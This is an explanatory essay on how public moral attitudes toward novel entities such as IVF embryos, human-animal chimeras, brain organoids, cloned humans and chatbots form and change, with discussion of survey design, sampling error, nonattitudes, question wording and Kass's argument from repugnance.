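# How public moral intuitions about novel entities form and shift over time

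## Novel entities, moral intuitions and what surveys record

A novel entity is something that has recently become possible, or that the public has recently encountered, and that existing moral categories do not clearly cover. Examples include human embryos in laboratory dishes in the 1970s and chatbots that talk about their feelings today. People tend to judge such things quickly, often before legislators or philosophers have reached a settled view, and some of those first judgments later change. Approval of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was high early on and rose further, while most people continued to condemn human cloning. Moral concern for sentient AI fell between 2021 and 2026, according to AIMS, a repeated US survey on the subject.

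### The entities

In IVF, a clinic combines egg and sperm outside the body and transfers a resulting embryo to the womb. The first IVF birth was in 1978, and *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025) gives an estimate of 13 to 17 million by 2024. A clone is an organism with the same nuclear DNA as an existing one. Human cloning became a public question after Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, although nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists.

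In everyday use, a human-animal chimera is an animal that carries living human cells. The National Academies' *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras* (2021) uses "neural chimera" more narrowly, for an animal that received the human cells as an embryo, before its nervous system formed. Brain organoids, called "neural organoids" in the report, are three-dimensional cultures of neurons and their supporting cells, grown from stem cells. In 2021 they were generally less than 4 millimetres across and had at most 2 or 3 million cells, compared with about 100 billion in an adult human brain.

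Researchers have since combined the two technologies. Lavazza (2026), in *When sentience becomes a moving target*, describes mice that were genetically modified so that much of the cerebral cortex would not develop. Researchers then filled the empty space with human organoids, which raises the question of whether the result is a mouse with a graft or something else. The National Academies had already asked whether organoids might feel pain, and whether chimeras violate a boundary between humans and animals that many cultures value.

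Social robots are machines with bodies, built to interact with people through speech, gaze or gesture. A well-known example is Paro, a robotic seal that care homes give to patients with dementia. Chatbots have no body and converse in text or speech. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the best-known ones have run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce language from very large collections of text.

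### Acceptability, moral status and liking

Survey questions about novel entities often conflate acceptability, moral status, and liking or fear, which respondents can keep separate. Acceptability judgments concern whether a practice, such as IVF or making chimeras, is permissible or wrong. Moral status concerns the entity itself. A being has moral status if and only if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*. Liking or fear may accompany either judgment or neither. A person can find a mouse with human brain tissue disturbing and still want the research to continue, or enjoy a chatbot's company and see nothing wrong with deleting it.

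People's answers about IVF can differ widely from their answers about the status of embryos. *Americans overwhelmingly say access to IVF is a good thing* (Pew Research Center, 2024) reports on a survey of 8,709 US adults in April 2024, two months after the Alabama Supreme Court decided that frozen embryos could count as children. Seven in ten called access to IVF a good thing and 8% called it a bad one. In its abortion report on the same survey, Pew Research Center (2024) found that the statement "human life begins at conception, so an embryo is a person with ..." described the views of 35% of adults extremely or very well, and did not describe the views of 45% well. Among the 35%, 59% called access to IVF good and 13% called it bad. About one in five US adults (59% of 35%) therefore both affirms the personhood of embryos and welcomes a practice that routinely leaves embryos unused.

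These people need not be confused. Some may picture IVF without discarded embryos, and others may think that a wanted child outweighs the loss. Some may have agreed with "life begins at conception" and paid little attention to the clause about rights. The percentages don't distinguish between these explanations. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) asked a narrower question and found more doubt. A quarter of adults favoured a law against destroying embryos created in IVF, about a third opposed one, and 4 in 10 took neither side. Wording also affects answers about an embryo's status. Only about a quarter of AP-NORC's respondents strongly identified with the idea that a fertilised egg has the same rights as a pregnant woman, which is a stronger claim than the one Pew offered.

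Researchers also cannot safely infer whether people think an entity has moral status from how acceptable they find a given treatment of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring a being's moral status from how wrong it is to treat it in some way, because the wrongness may have another source. Kant, for instance, held that cruelty to animals is wrong because it may lead people to mistreat humans. Someone who objects to kicking a robot dog may reason similarly, without believing that the robot matters for its own sake.

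Mind perception, the attribution of mental capacities to something, is an intermediate step between encountering an entity and judging its moral status. Psychologists commonly divide these capacities into experience (the capacity to feel) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). Believing that a robot can plan is different from judging what anyone owes it, though the belief may well influence the judgment.

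### Intuitions, considered judgments and attitudes

A moral intuition is a judgment of right or wrong that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave the term its standard modern definition, in which the judgment appears suddenly, with a feeling of good or bad, and the person is not aware of having searched for or weighed evidence. Haidt contrasted this with moral reasoning, which is deliberate and takes effort, and argued that people usually reason afterwards to support a verdict they have already reached. He presented this as a plausible model of how people judge and did not claim that they ought to judge that way.

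A considered judgment, a term from the philosopher John Rawls, has to meet conditions that an intuition does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the person should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also excluded hesitant judgments. A considered judgment may rest on inference, and it may agree with the first intuition or overturn it. Few survey answers about novel entities would meet these conditions. Most respondents know little about organoids, and those who know most about IVF have often been through it and have a stake in the answer.

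An attitude is broader than either and need not be moral. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define it as a person's general evaluation of a target, such as a person, an issue or a brand of coffee. Psychologists mostly agree that people can store attitudes in memory and retrieve them, though some think people construct an attitude each time they need one. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, report that attitudes that carry moral weight for their holders seem universally and objectively true to them and are comparatively resistant to authority and peers. Two respondents who tick "oppose" on chimera research may therefore differ considerably in how easily they would change their answer.

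Questionnaire answers don't show whether respondents are reporting an intuition or a reasoned judgment, and the method of asking influences which one they give. Haidt complained that the classic moral interview, in which a researcher challenges the respondent at every turn, produces unnaturally reasoned judgments. An online survey that allows a few seconds per item probably elicits too little reasoning.

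### What each survey design can show

A single poll shows how people answered one wording of a question at one time. With a good sample, it can also show differences between groups. Pew, for example, found that 63% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats called access to IVF good. A single poll cannot show a trend, and it is weak evidence about causes, since people who answer differently also differ in many other ways.

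In a repeated cross-section, the pollster asks a new sample the same question each time. The General Social Survey (GSS), which has tracked American opinion since 1972, mostly works this way. The design shows net change in the population but not how individuals changed their views. If 50% approve of something in two different years, perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps a fifth of the public switched to approval while another fifth switched away.

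Only a panel, which questions the same people more than once, can tell those cases apart. It also allows a measure of response instability, meaning how often a person answers the same moral question differently on different occasions. The price, as Vaisey (2023), in *How common is opinion change*, notes, is a shorter time span. People also drop out, and repeated questioning may itself set them thinking about a subject they would otherwise have ignored. (The word can mislead. Pew draws its respondents from a standing "American Trends Panel", but a question that it asks them only once still yields a single poll.)

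A vignette experiment tests how details in a description affect people's answers. The researcher writes several versions of a short description, gives each participant one at random, and compares the answers. For example, half the participants might read that an organoid responds to damage and half that it does not. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference in average answers larger than chance would produce shows the effect of that sentence. The experiment does not show whether people would encounter such a sentence elsewhere or remember it a month later.

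### Where a trend comes from

Opinion in a population can move because people change their minds. It can also move through cohort replacement, in which younger people take the place of older ones and no individual changes at all. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, separated the two with 39,772 GSS answers from 1973 to 2018. The method they used fits a straight-line equation in which approval depends on the year of the survey and the respondent's year of birth:

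approval = a + b × (survey year) + c × (birth year)

The change within cohorts is b times the number of years that have passed. The contribution of replacement is c times the rise in the population's average year of birth. As a hypothetical example, if b is 0.5 percentage points, c is 0.3, and the average birth year rises by 16 over two decades, then change within cohorts accounts for 10 points of the trend and replacement for 4.8.

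Kranjac and Wagmiller found that cohort replacement and individual change both contributed to the shift in attitudes toward same-sex relationships after 2002, but that individual change contributed more, which is unusual. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 items from GSS panels between 2006 and 2014 and found a pattern closer to settled dispositions than to people actively updating their views. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024) compares 56 items in eight countries and finds that replacement seems to account for more of the change on sensitive issues.

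Replacement changes opinion slowly, however. If 8% of adults are replaced over five years, and the newcomers' approval rate is 20 points higher than that of the people they replace, overall approval rises by 1.6 points. Surveys about AI sometimes record large swings over a few years, which must come mostly from something other than replacement.

With new technology, the meaning of a survey question may change even when its wording stays the same. A person who heard "robot" in 2012 might have pictured a factory arm or a vacuum cleaner, but in 2026 may picture a humanoid machine that holds a conversation. The meaning of "brain organoid" has shifted within five years. By the time of the Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), researchers could keep organoids alive for years and join several into working circuits. The equation above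 doesn't correct for this problem, because a change of reference that affects every age group at once looks the same as people changing their minds. Pollsters can fix the reference by describing the entity in the question, but the description then becomes outdated.

### When a difference between polls is real

Two polls differ partly by luck of the draw. If a share p₁ of n₁ people approve in the first and a share p₂ of n₂ in the second, and both are independent random samples, the standard error of the difference is

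SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

and the 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed difference to 1.96 above it. Take 50% approval in one year and 55% in a later one, with 1,000 people each time. The standard error is √(0.00025 + 0.0002475), or about 2.2 percentage points. The estimated rise is 5 points, with an interval of about 0.6 to 9.4. So there was probably some rise, but it could have been trivial or close to twice the headline figure. Had the second poll shown 54%, the interval would have included zero.

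A panel of the same size measures change more precisely, because it interviews the same people each time and much of the sampling error cancels out. If 10% of 1,000 panel members switch to approval and 5% switch away, the net rise is again 5 points, but the interval narrows to roughly 2.6 to 7.4 points.

All this covers only sampling error. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, an analysis of 10,443 US general-election polls from 1998 to 2025, puts real-world uncertainty at about double the reported margin, partly because some groups are harder to reach or less willing to answer. Doubling the margin in the worked case would give an interval from about −4 to 14. That is probably too wide for comparing two rounds of one survey with unchanged methods, because a constant bias cancels out, but it may be about right for comparing results from two different pollsters.

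### Human judgments in AI training

Developers also use human judgments of this sort to train chatbots. They first train a language model on text and then adjust its behaviour, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score r. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean even odds and a one-point lead means about 73%. Further training steers the chatbot towards answers that score highly. Developers also write principles, such as rules about honesty or harm, and may have a model, instead of a human rater, compare answers against them.

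When a request has moral content, the raters' choices amount to a single poll of a small and unusual sample. One-time elicitation means collecting such judgments once and treating them as a fixed target. If the public later changes its mind about, say, what people owe to chatbots, the reward model's scores stay the same until someone gathers new comparisons. The larger worry is value lock-in, in which one period's values become entrenched and hard to correct. This could happen if people who take moral advice from a chatbot absorb the older judgments and then repeat them when the developer next asks for ratings.

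## Opinions formed while answering and the case of human-animal chimeras

People will answer survey questions about things they have never considered. Human-animal chimeras are a useful test of how informative such answers are, because few people have any experience of them or know how researchers make them. Pollsters still find clear majorities, sometimes in favour and sometimes against.

### Nonattitudes

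In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used a panel that the University of Michigan interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On one item, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, people's answers correlated weakly over two years and about as weakly over four. If people were gradually changing their minds, a correlation of 0.3 over two years would fall to about 0.3², or 0.09, over four. A correlation that stays at 0.3 suggests that a small group has fixed opinions and a larger group answers more or less at random. Converse called the larger group's answers "nonattitudes".

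Christopher Achen argued in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that vague questions could make opinions look less stable than they are. Someone with a steady view may answer a vague question differently on two days because the question fits that view poorly. After correcting for this, Achen found far more stability.

George Bishop and colleagues avoided the vagueness problem by asking about a law that did not exist. For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), they asked people in the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act. About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. In 1995 *The Washington Post* repeated the question, telling some respondents that President Clinton wanted the act repealed and others that Republicans in Congress did. Respondents then tended to answer along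 party lines, forming an opinion from the only cue they had.

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued more generally that most people hold many partly conflicting "considerations", meaning reasons to lean one way or the other. They answer a question using whichever considerations come to mind, which depend on recent news, the preceding questions and the question's wording.

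Suppose 60% of the considerations that a person could recall about chimeras favour the research, and the person answers a poll by recalling three at random and going with the majority. The chance of a favourable answer is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. If the pollster mentions patients waiting for organs, so that one of the three considerations is always favourable, the person needs only one more out of two, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.4², or 84%. In a population of such people, approval would rise by 19 points without anyone revising a belief.

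An opinion can be absent, weak or ambivalent, and this affects how it is likely to change. People with no opinion tend to choose "don't know" if the pollster offers it, and otherwise guess or follow a cue. People with a weak opinion lean consistently one way but change their minds easily when they get new information. Ambivalent people have serious reasons on both sides, such as a relative on a transplant list and a dislike of farming animals for organs, and more information may not settle the matter for them.

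People can choose the middle option in a survey for different reasons. *Critiquing imaginaries of 'the public' in UK dialogue around animal research* raises this problem with a British poll in which 31% neither agreed nor disagreed with a statement about trust in regulation. The pollsters took the figure as evidence that some people felt they knew too little to answer, but some may have been ambivalent, or unwilling to reduce their view to "for" or "against". Pollsters can partly separate these groups by offering a "don't know" option, asking how certain people are, and asking for reasons on both sides.

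### Growing a human organ in a pig

Much of the polling on chimeras concerns one possible use, relieving the shortage of donor organs. *Will Human-Animal Chimeras Cause Moral Confusion?* (Devolder, Rottman and colleagues, 2025) describes how this would work. Researchers would alter the genes of a pig embryo so that it could not grow a particular organ, such as a pancreas, and then inject human stem cells, which should form the missing organ. A sow would carry the embryo to term, and surgeons would eventually transplant the organ into a patient. Most of the pig's other tissues would be mostly pig cells with some human cells. If the stem cells came from the patient, the organ would match and the patient would not need lifelong anti-rejection drugs. Xenotransplantation differs in that the patient receives an organ that is mostly pig.

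In September 2015 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped funding research that puts human stem cells into early animal embryos, and in August 2016 it asked for comments on relaxing the rule. Kantor (2017), in *Public Support in the U.S. for Human-Animal Chimera Research*, surveyed 1,058 US adults online and found 52.4% in favour of the research, 25.1% neutral and 22.6% opposed. The questionnaire's introduction mentioned organ transplants, which Kantor conceded may have made people more likely to approve.

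Only 32% of Kantor's respondents said they had thought about chimera research before. Of those, 15% were opposed, compared with 26% of everyone else. Kantor suggested that outreach might therefore reduce opposition, but people who have thought about chimeras probably differ from the rest in other ways, such as their interest in science.

Kantor's neutral respondents look more like people without an opinion than people torn between two. Of these respondents, 16% had thought about the research before, compared with 44% of supporters and 22% of opponents. About half of the opponents had not thought about chimeras, but 48% were against all animal research. They may well have formed their view of chimeras during the survey, based on a conviction they already had.

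Andrew Crane and colleagues reported stronger support in *The American Public Is Ready to Accept Human-Animal Chimera Research* (2020). According to Medical Xpress' *Survey finds American support for human-animal chimera research* (2020), the researchers recruited 430 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $1 each. Francis Shen, a law professor on the team, said participants had known "next to nothing" about the subject, so the team explained it in steps, with pictures, and asked them to answer from their personal feelings.

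According to VICE, the researchers first asked whether it was acceptable to inject human stem cells into a pig embryo that could not make a pancreas. They asked those who said yes about placing the embryo in a sow and letting a pig with a human pancreas be born, and asked those who said yes again about transplanting the pancreas into a person. Eighty-two percent accepted the first step, and 59% accepted all three. This design probably favours agreement, because each yes leads to a question one step closer to a patient. It also gives respondents no way to reject the embryo experiment but accept the transplant.

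The questions came from a survey by researchers at CiRA, Kyoto University's centre for stem cell research. In CiRA's *Public support growing human organs in animals* (2017), more than 60% of 520 members of the Japanese public were open to growing a human pancreas in a pig. CiRA (2020) compared Japan with the United States. In both countries about one person in five rejected every step, but only two in five Japanese respondents accepted the transplant, compared with three in five Americans. The two publics therefore disagreed about the later steps but hardly at all about mixing cells in an embryo. If both samples had been random, the 95% interval for the gap over transplants would be about 13 to 25 points.

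Support also depended on where the human cells might end up. In the US sample, 73% accepted human cells in a pig's liver, 61% in its heart, 51% in its brain and 44% in its sperm or eggs. Brain and reproductive cells also had the least support in Japan. Misao Fujita, who led the Japanese research, suggested that people worry about humanlike consciousness and about animals passing human genes to their offspring, although the researchers had not asked respondents for their reasons. Kantor's respondents were also more cautious about the central nervous system, with 43% considering chimera research on it appropriate.

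The objection to reproductive cells may be the firmer of the two. Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences commissioned group discussions and a survey about animals containing human material. Ipsos MORI's *Exploring the Boundaries* (2010) reports that participants in the discussions found changes to reproductive systems the least acceptable. They often treated the brain as just another internal organ, because they did not expect the experiments to alter how an animal thinks.

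In a 2021 letter criticizing Crane's paper, Bolo, Wills and Maschke argued that public attitudes were more complicated than the headline figures suggested. They questioned the use of Mechanical Turk and pointed out that chimera research covers very different projects. Crane, Shen and Low (2021), in *Continuing the Dialog on Human-Animal Chimerism*, largely conceded both points. They agreed that the sample was too small and uniform to represent Americans in general, and that attitudes would probably shift if the research targeted the brain or reproductive organs. They still thought the results were a solid basis for discussion, and said they had not designed the survey to measure approval of any particular policy. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, which had called on the NIH to lift its moratorium.

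### How a stated purpose changes the answer

The clearest evidence about question wording comes from Britain, where Parliament debated hybrid embryos in 2007 and 2008. Scientists wanted to make "cytoplasmic hybrids" by putting the nucleus of a human cell into an animal egg whose own nucleus had been removed. The resulting embryo is less than 0.1% nonhuman. *What Does the British Public Think About Human-Animal Hybrid Embryos?* (Jones, 2009) compares the polls that both sides quoted. The 2007 figures below come from a survey for the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the UK's regulator of embryo research. The others come from the polling firms ComRes, ORB and Populus, in that order.

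| Date | Description of the research | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | Mostly human embryos with a little animal material, "purely for research" | 35% | 48% |
| July 2007, same survey | Research on Parkinson's and motor neurone disease | 61% | 25% |
| 26–28 March 2008 | Animal-human embryos | 33% | 60% |
| 27–29 March 2008 | "Part-human part-animal" embryos, no purpose given | 28% | 67% |
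| Early April 2008 | Mostly human embryos, to help understand Parkinson's and Alzheimer's | 50% | 30% |

Opposition was at least 60% at the end of March and 30% in April. The public is very unlikely to have changed its mind that much within two weeks. Besides the difference in purpose, the April question, which The Times/Populus' *United Kingdom* (2008) gives in full, told people that implanting the embryos, or studying them for more than 14 days, would be illegal. These assurances may have affected the answers. In the responses reported in HFEA's *United Kingdom* (2007), 41% worried that someone might put hybrid embryos into a woman or an animal despite the law.

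Even strong opposition was a poor sign of a settled opinion. Independent Catholic News' *Poll shows most oppose human-animal embryo experiments* reports that 51% of respondents to ORB's poll for the Catholic Media Office "strongly" opposed the embryos. If both samples were representative, at least a fifth of the public would have strongly opposed the embryos when ORB described them but not opposed them when Populus did.

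Jones concluded that the British were spontaneously against hybrid embryos and approved only if the work was likely to produce treatments. Jones cited a May 2008 ComRes poll in which opposition rose to as much as 70% once the pollsters mentioned alternatives. But the phrase "part-human part-animal" is also a cue, and probably makes people picture something more like a centaur than a cell with a trace of cow material. On Zaller's account, neither wording gives the true figure, because many people do not have a single opinion before they are asked.

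Politicians used the polls as if they showed settled public views. In a parliamentary motion, *Public Attitudes To Animal-Human Hybrids*, Taylor (2008) welcomed the 60% opposition in the March ComRes poll, and another MP quoted ORB's 67% in the Commons. MPs approved the research by 336 votes to 176. A year earlier, in its *Select Committee on Science and Technology Fifth Report*, the Science and Technology Committee was unconvinced that the wider public's views were clear, which was a fair reading of the evidence then and afterwards.

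Some people did have firm views. In every open consultation and online vote that Jones found, opponents outnumbered supporters, with 45% to 90% opposed. People who volunteer an opinion are a poor guide to the public, but the results suggest that those who cared most were mainly against. CiRA's researchers found that Japanese opponents based their rejection on personal values and seemed unlikely to change their minds if given more scientific information. Ipsos MORI estimated that around 15% of the British population objects even to research on human health problems.

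The same British survey measured the effect of purpose more cleanly than the hybrid-embryo polls did. Among respondents told that the research addressed human health problems, 48% called it acceptable and 31% unacceptable, compared with 40% and 37% among those not told. If each version went to half of the 1,046 people interviewed, the 8-point gain in acceptance has a 95% interval of about 2 to 14 points. Mentioning health in general terms therefore had a real but moderate effect. The 26-point jump in the HFEA's survey came after the survey named particular diseases, which may be more persuasive because people can picture a patient.

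Purpose matters just as much when people compare different practices. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of 2,537 US adults, republished by Technology Networks as *Public Survey Backs Gene Engineering To Prevent Disease*, 70% thought it appropriate to engineer mosquitoes to limit disease, and 57% to engineer animals to grow organs or tissues for transplant. Support fell to 43% for more nutritious meat, 32% for bringing back an extinct species and 21% for glowing aquarium fish. Nearly half of those who objected to the fish said they saw no need for them. *What do people think about genetic engineering?* (Ramos, Almeida and Olsson, 2023) reviewed 53 surveys from several continents and found that people generally preferred medical uses of modified animals to uses in food.

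These responses can be consistent. Someone who accepts engineered pigs for transplants but rejects glowing fish may hold a stable principle that altering an animal needs a good reason. Someone who turns from opposing hybrid embryos to supporting them after hearing about Parkinson's disease may have learned something relevant. The evidence that people formed opinions while answering is instead that most respondents had not thought about the subject, and that mentioning alternatives moved them back again. Still, their answers were not random. In the US surveys, the best predictor of opposition to chimeras was opposition to animal research, while religious respondents in Crane's sample were nearly as willing as others to accept all three steps (55% against 59%). Many people apparently had no existing opinion about chimeras and based one on their fairly durable opinion about using animals.

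### Judgments about the chimera itself

The questions so far concern whether the research is acceptable. In *Crossing Species Boundaries* (2003), the ethicists Jason Robert and Françoise Baylis predicted that chimeras would also confuse people's ideas of moral status. They argued that people give humans a special standing simply for being human, and would not know what they owed to a creature between human and animal.

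Devolder and colleagues tested the prediction and found little evidence for it. They told 330 US adults about rats with implanted human brain tissue, adding that the tissue was not expected to change the rats' mental abilities. On moral rights, 84.5% chose the midpoint of the scale, which meant the same rights as ordinary animals. About three quarters rated such rats 0% human. In another study, 182 British adults compared a pig carrying human brain cells with a standard pig, on a scale where 4 meant that the two mattered equally and 7 that the chimera mattered much more. The average was 4.66. Here the researchers had not ruled out a change in the pig's abilities, which may explain why the average was slightly above 4.

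Someone with no opinion might also choose the midpoint, but the US participants clearly disagreed that brain implants blur the line between humans and animals. Their average answer was 2.01 out of 7, which indifference would not produce. They seem to have classed the chimera as an animal and applied their existing views about animals to it. It is unclear whether they would do the same with a creature that was half human by volume or that behaved strangely.

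### Comparisons over time

No published survey appears to have asked comparable national samples the same question about chimeras over several years, so nobody knows whether acceptance has risen or fallen. Crane's team surveyed 227 people in July 2018 and another 203 in June 2020, but the published figures combine the two groups. With groups this small, the share accepting all three steps would have had to change by about 9 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

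Polls on xenotransplantation are more plentiful, and surgeons have now transplanted a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient, in 2022, and pig kidneys, in 2024. Polls from before and after these operations cannot show whether they changed public opinion, because the questions differed. In 2018, Pew asked whether engineering animals to grow organs was an appropriate use of technology or took it too far, and 57% called it appropriate. In 2024, UNOS's *The public supports organ transplants from pigs* reported that 58.1% of more than 1,400 US adults agreed with using pig organs. UNOS, a US transplant organisation, also offered "it depends", which 28.3% chose, and it counted those people as supporters when it announced that nearly nine in ten were in favour. Many of them may be ambivalent, or waiting to hear about the risks. In another US survey, which Healio's *Survey shows Americans receptive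 to pig-to-human transplants, but concerned about viruses* (2024) describes, 54% were concerned about viruses.

Asking people about their own bodies also changes their answers, though not in a consistent direction. *Attitudes toward pig islet xenotransplantation for type 1 diabetes* reports that 91.7% of patients at an Austrian transplant clinic were willing in general to accept insulin-producing cells from pigs if these improved quality of life or survival, but only about half said they would accept them for themselves. Of UNOS's respondents, 64.3% were willing to accept a pig organ for themselves, given similar risks and benefits, slightly more than supported the practice in general.

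*Strong Public Support in UK for animal-to-human organ transplants* (Pacho, Al-Haboubi and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first representative British survey on the subject, of more than 3,000 people. In it, 19% said doctors should "definitely" be allowed to give patients organs from modified pigs, and 46% said "probably". Taking the survey itself shifted opinion slightly, as the proportion against fell by five percent after people had worked through the questionnaire, which contained some basic information.

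Europe's Eurobarometer surveys are the nearest thing to a long series. Ramos and colleagues report that approval of genetically modified animals for transplants and medicines fell considerably between 1991 and 2010, with a low of about three in ten in 2005. But approval of medicines from modified cows rose between 2002 and 2010. Their review combines transplants with medicines in its main comparison, and the number of countries surveyed grew from 12 to 27, so changes in the questions and in who was surveyed may explain part of the decline. In *Why ask about public attitudes toward xenotransplantation now?*, Pacho, Cronin and colleagues (2026) call public views on the subject "highly changeable" and want researchers to track them over time, now that the first clinical trial of pig kidneys is under way.

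## Repugnance and the case of human cloning

In Britain, opposition to hybrid embryos roughly halved when pollsters mentioned diseases that the research might help treat. Opposition to human cloning has been much firmer. Since 1997, large majorities of Americans have condemned cloning that would produce a child, whatever purpose pollsters suggested. The best-known defence of that reaction is that cloning a human being is repugnant and that people should trust the feeling.

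### Repugnance, fear and unnaturalness

Repugnance is revulsion at something and a wish to have nothing to do with it. Its physical form is disgust. In *The Yuck Factor When Disgust Meets Discovery*, the psychologist Paul Rozin describes the typical facial expression (wrinkled nose, dropped jaw, tongue out) and suggests that the reaction probably began as a way to avoid contagious illness. Moral repugnance is a similar feeling about conduct. *The Challenge of the Yuck Factor in Public Acceptance* gives the example of human cloning, which is morally repugnant to people who think it conflicts with human dignity.

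Fear, by contrast, concerns a possible harm. Someone may fear a nuclear power station without finding it repellent. A sense of unnaturalness is a belief that something departs from the normal course of things, and it need not involve strong feeling or even a moral verdict. In 2004 the polling firm Gallup called back a 73-year-old respondent named Dolores, who thought reproductive cloning was always wrong but did not see it as a moral or religious matter. "It's not natural and I can see no purpose to it," she said.

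A reasoned objection rests on a harm or a wrong, and people who hold it should drop it if the harm turns out not to exist. The most common scientific objection to human cloning, that it is unsafe, is of this kind. In First Things' *Sound and “Ethical” Fury Against Human Cloning Signifying Nothing*, a Professor Surani attributes the ban on human cloning to animal experiments in which most of the cloned embryos were abnormal. If cloning became safe, that objection would no longer apply, but a person who found cloning repugnant might still feel the same way about it.

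### Kass's argument

Leon Kass, who trained as a physician and biochemist and later chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, published "The Wisdom of Repugnance" in *The New Republic* in June 1997, a few months after the news about Dolly. Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, gives a longer version. The argument has four premises:

1. Almost everyone finds the prospect of cloning a human being repugnant.
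2. In crucial cases, repugnance expresses a moral insight that people cannot fully put into words.
3. Human cloning is one of those cases.
4. Widespread repugnance is therefore initial evidence of a wrong, and anyone who wants to dismiss it has the burden of proof.

Kass concludes that human cloning is unethical in itself, and that governments should ban it.

To support the first premise, Kass relied on the words people used, such as "grotesque" and "revolting", and on the variety of people who used them, from believers to atheists. Polls at the time showed widespread disapproval, but people can disapprove of something without being revolted by it, and nobody had yet measured revulsion.

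Kass supports the second premise with examples: father-daughter incest even with consent, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape and murder. He argues that people's horror at these acts is not suspect just because they cannot fully justify it. Rape and murder are poor examples, since anyone can say what is wrong with them, but the other cases are harder to explain. When psychologists have described siblings having consensual sex, or a family eating its dead dog, most people have quickly called the behaviour wrong, and have still done so after the researchers ruled out any harm. Critics take this as a sign that the judgment has no basis. Kass thinks it needs no further justification, and he distrusts people who explain the horror of incest only by the genetic risks of inbreeding.

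A more damaging objection is that disgust has often reflected prejudice. Many people once felt revulsion at interracial marriage and homosexuality, and mistook the feeling for moral insight. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum therefore considers repugnance morally unreliable, and the bioethicist Gregory Pence would distrust it until someone gives an independent reason to trust it. In his essay, Kass blames feminism, the gay rights movement and the acceptance of divorce for making cloning harder to condemn. Readers who welcome those changes have a reason to doubt the same sensibility when he applies it to cloning.

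Kass replies that only some repugnance is wise. That is reasonable, since a faculty can be fallible and still informative, as eyesight is. But people can check their eyesight by touching things, and Kass offers no comparable check on which cases are "crucial". If the check is whether reflection turns up good reasons, then the moral judgment rests mainly on those reasons rather than on the repugnance.

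Kass admits that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, "though, one must add, not always for the better". This qualification makes the theory very hard to refute, because lasting repugnance counts as wisdom and its loss may count as moral decline.

To show that cloning belongs with incest and not with mere novelties, Kass gives reasons, while insisting that they capture only part of what is wrong:

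- A first attempt would be a dangerous experiment on a child who could not consent.
- The child would be a twin of its own parent, and people would always compare it with the original.
- Choosing a child's whole genetic make-up would turn procreation into manufacture.
- Parents who chose it would be exercising a kind of despotism, since they would expect the child to live up to a life already lived.

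Defenders of cloning usually answer the point about identity by saying that a clone of the actor Mel Gibson would not be Mel Gibson. Kass replies that the same people insist on the donor's consent, which would be puzzling if genes had nothing to do with identity. This reply is clever but not decisive, because a man might object to a clinic using his sperm without permission even if he didn't believe the child would be him.

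The law professor John Robertson argued that cloning merely continues forms of assisted reproduction that society already allows. Kass answers that this continuity may also show that the earlier steps were mistakes. Yet he says that the shift from begetting children to making them had "already begun with IVF", which most Americans accept. The public evidently either does not share his objection to that shift or does not apply it consistently.

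The fourth premise depends on the other three. Many bioethicists reject it outright. BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* summarises their view that policy should rest on rationality, not on responses that evolved to deal with dangers such as spiders. Kass would answer that rational debate in bioethics had shrunk to questions of consent and bodily harm, so repugnance might be the only defence left for anything deeper.

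### What people feel about cloning

In *Emotional Reactions to Human Reproductive Cloning* (2016), the philosopher Joshua May tested the first premise by surveying 226 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants read a short explanation of cloning, said whether it was immoral and whether it should be illegal, and wrote down any emotions that came to mind. They saw lists of emotions to choose from only afterward.

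Only 26 people (11.5%) mentioned disgust or anything like it before seeing the lists. After seeing them, 31% selected "disgust or repugnance", about the same as fear (31.9%) and fewer than anxiety (44.7%). The most common feeling was interest or curiosity, at 67.7%. In an earlier poll, CNN/Time's *America* (1997), taken just after the news about Dolly, 69% of 1,005 adults were scared by the possibility of human cloning.

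About 70 participants selected disgust, and about 63 of them were among the 107 who thought cloning immoral (59% of that group). Only about 7 of the other 119, who were undecided or saw nothing wrong with cloning, selected it. This matters because Kass appeals to a feeling he expects readers to share already. May points out that some of the 63 might also have ticked "repugnance" simply to express disapproval.

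Kass's defenders could argue instead that cloning intuitively seems wrong to most people, whatever emotion they feel. They could also say that society has lost a reaction it once had. May replies that defenders who make the first argument give up the special authority of disgust, and that those who make the second concede that "our" present feelings are no guide.

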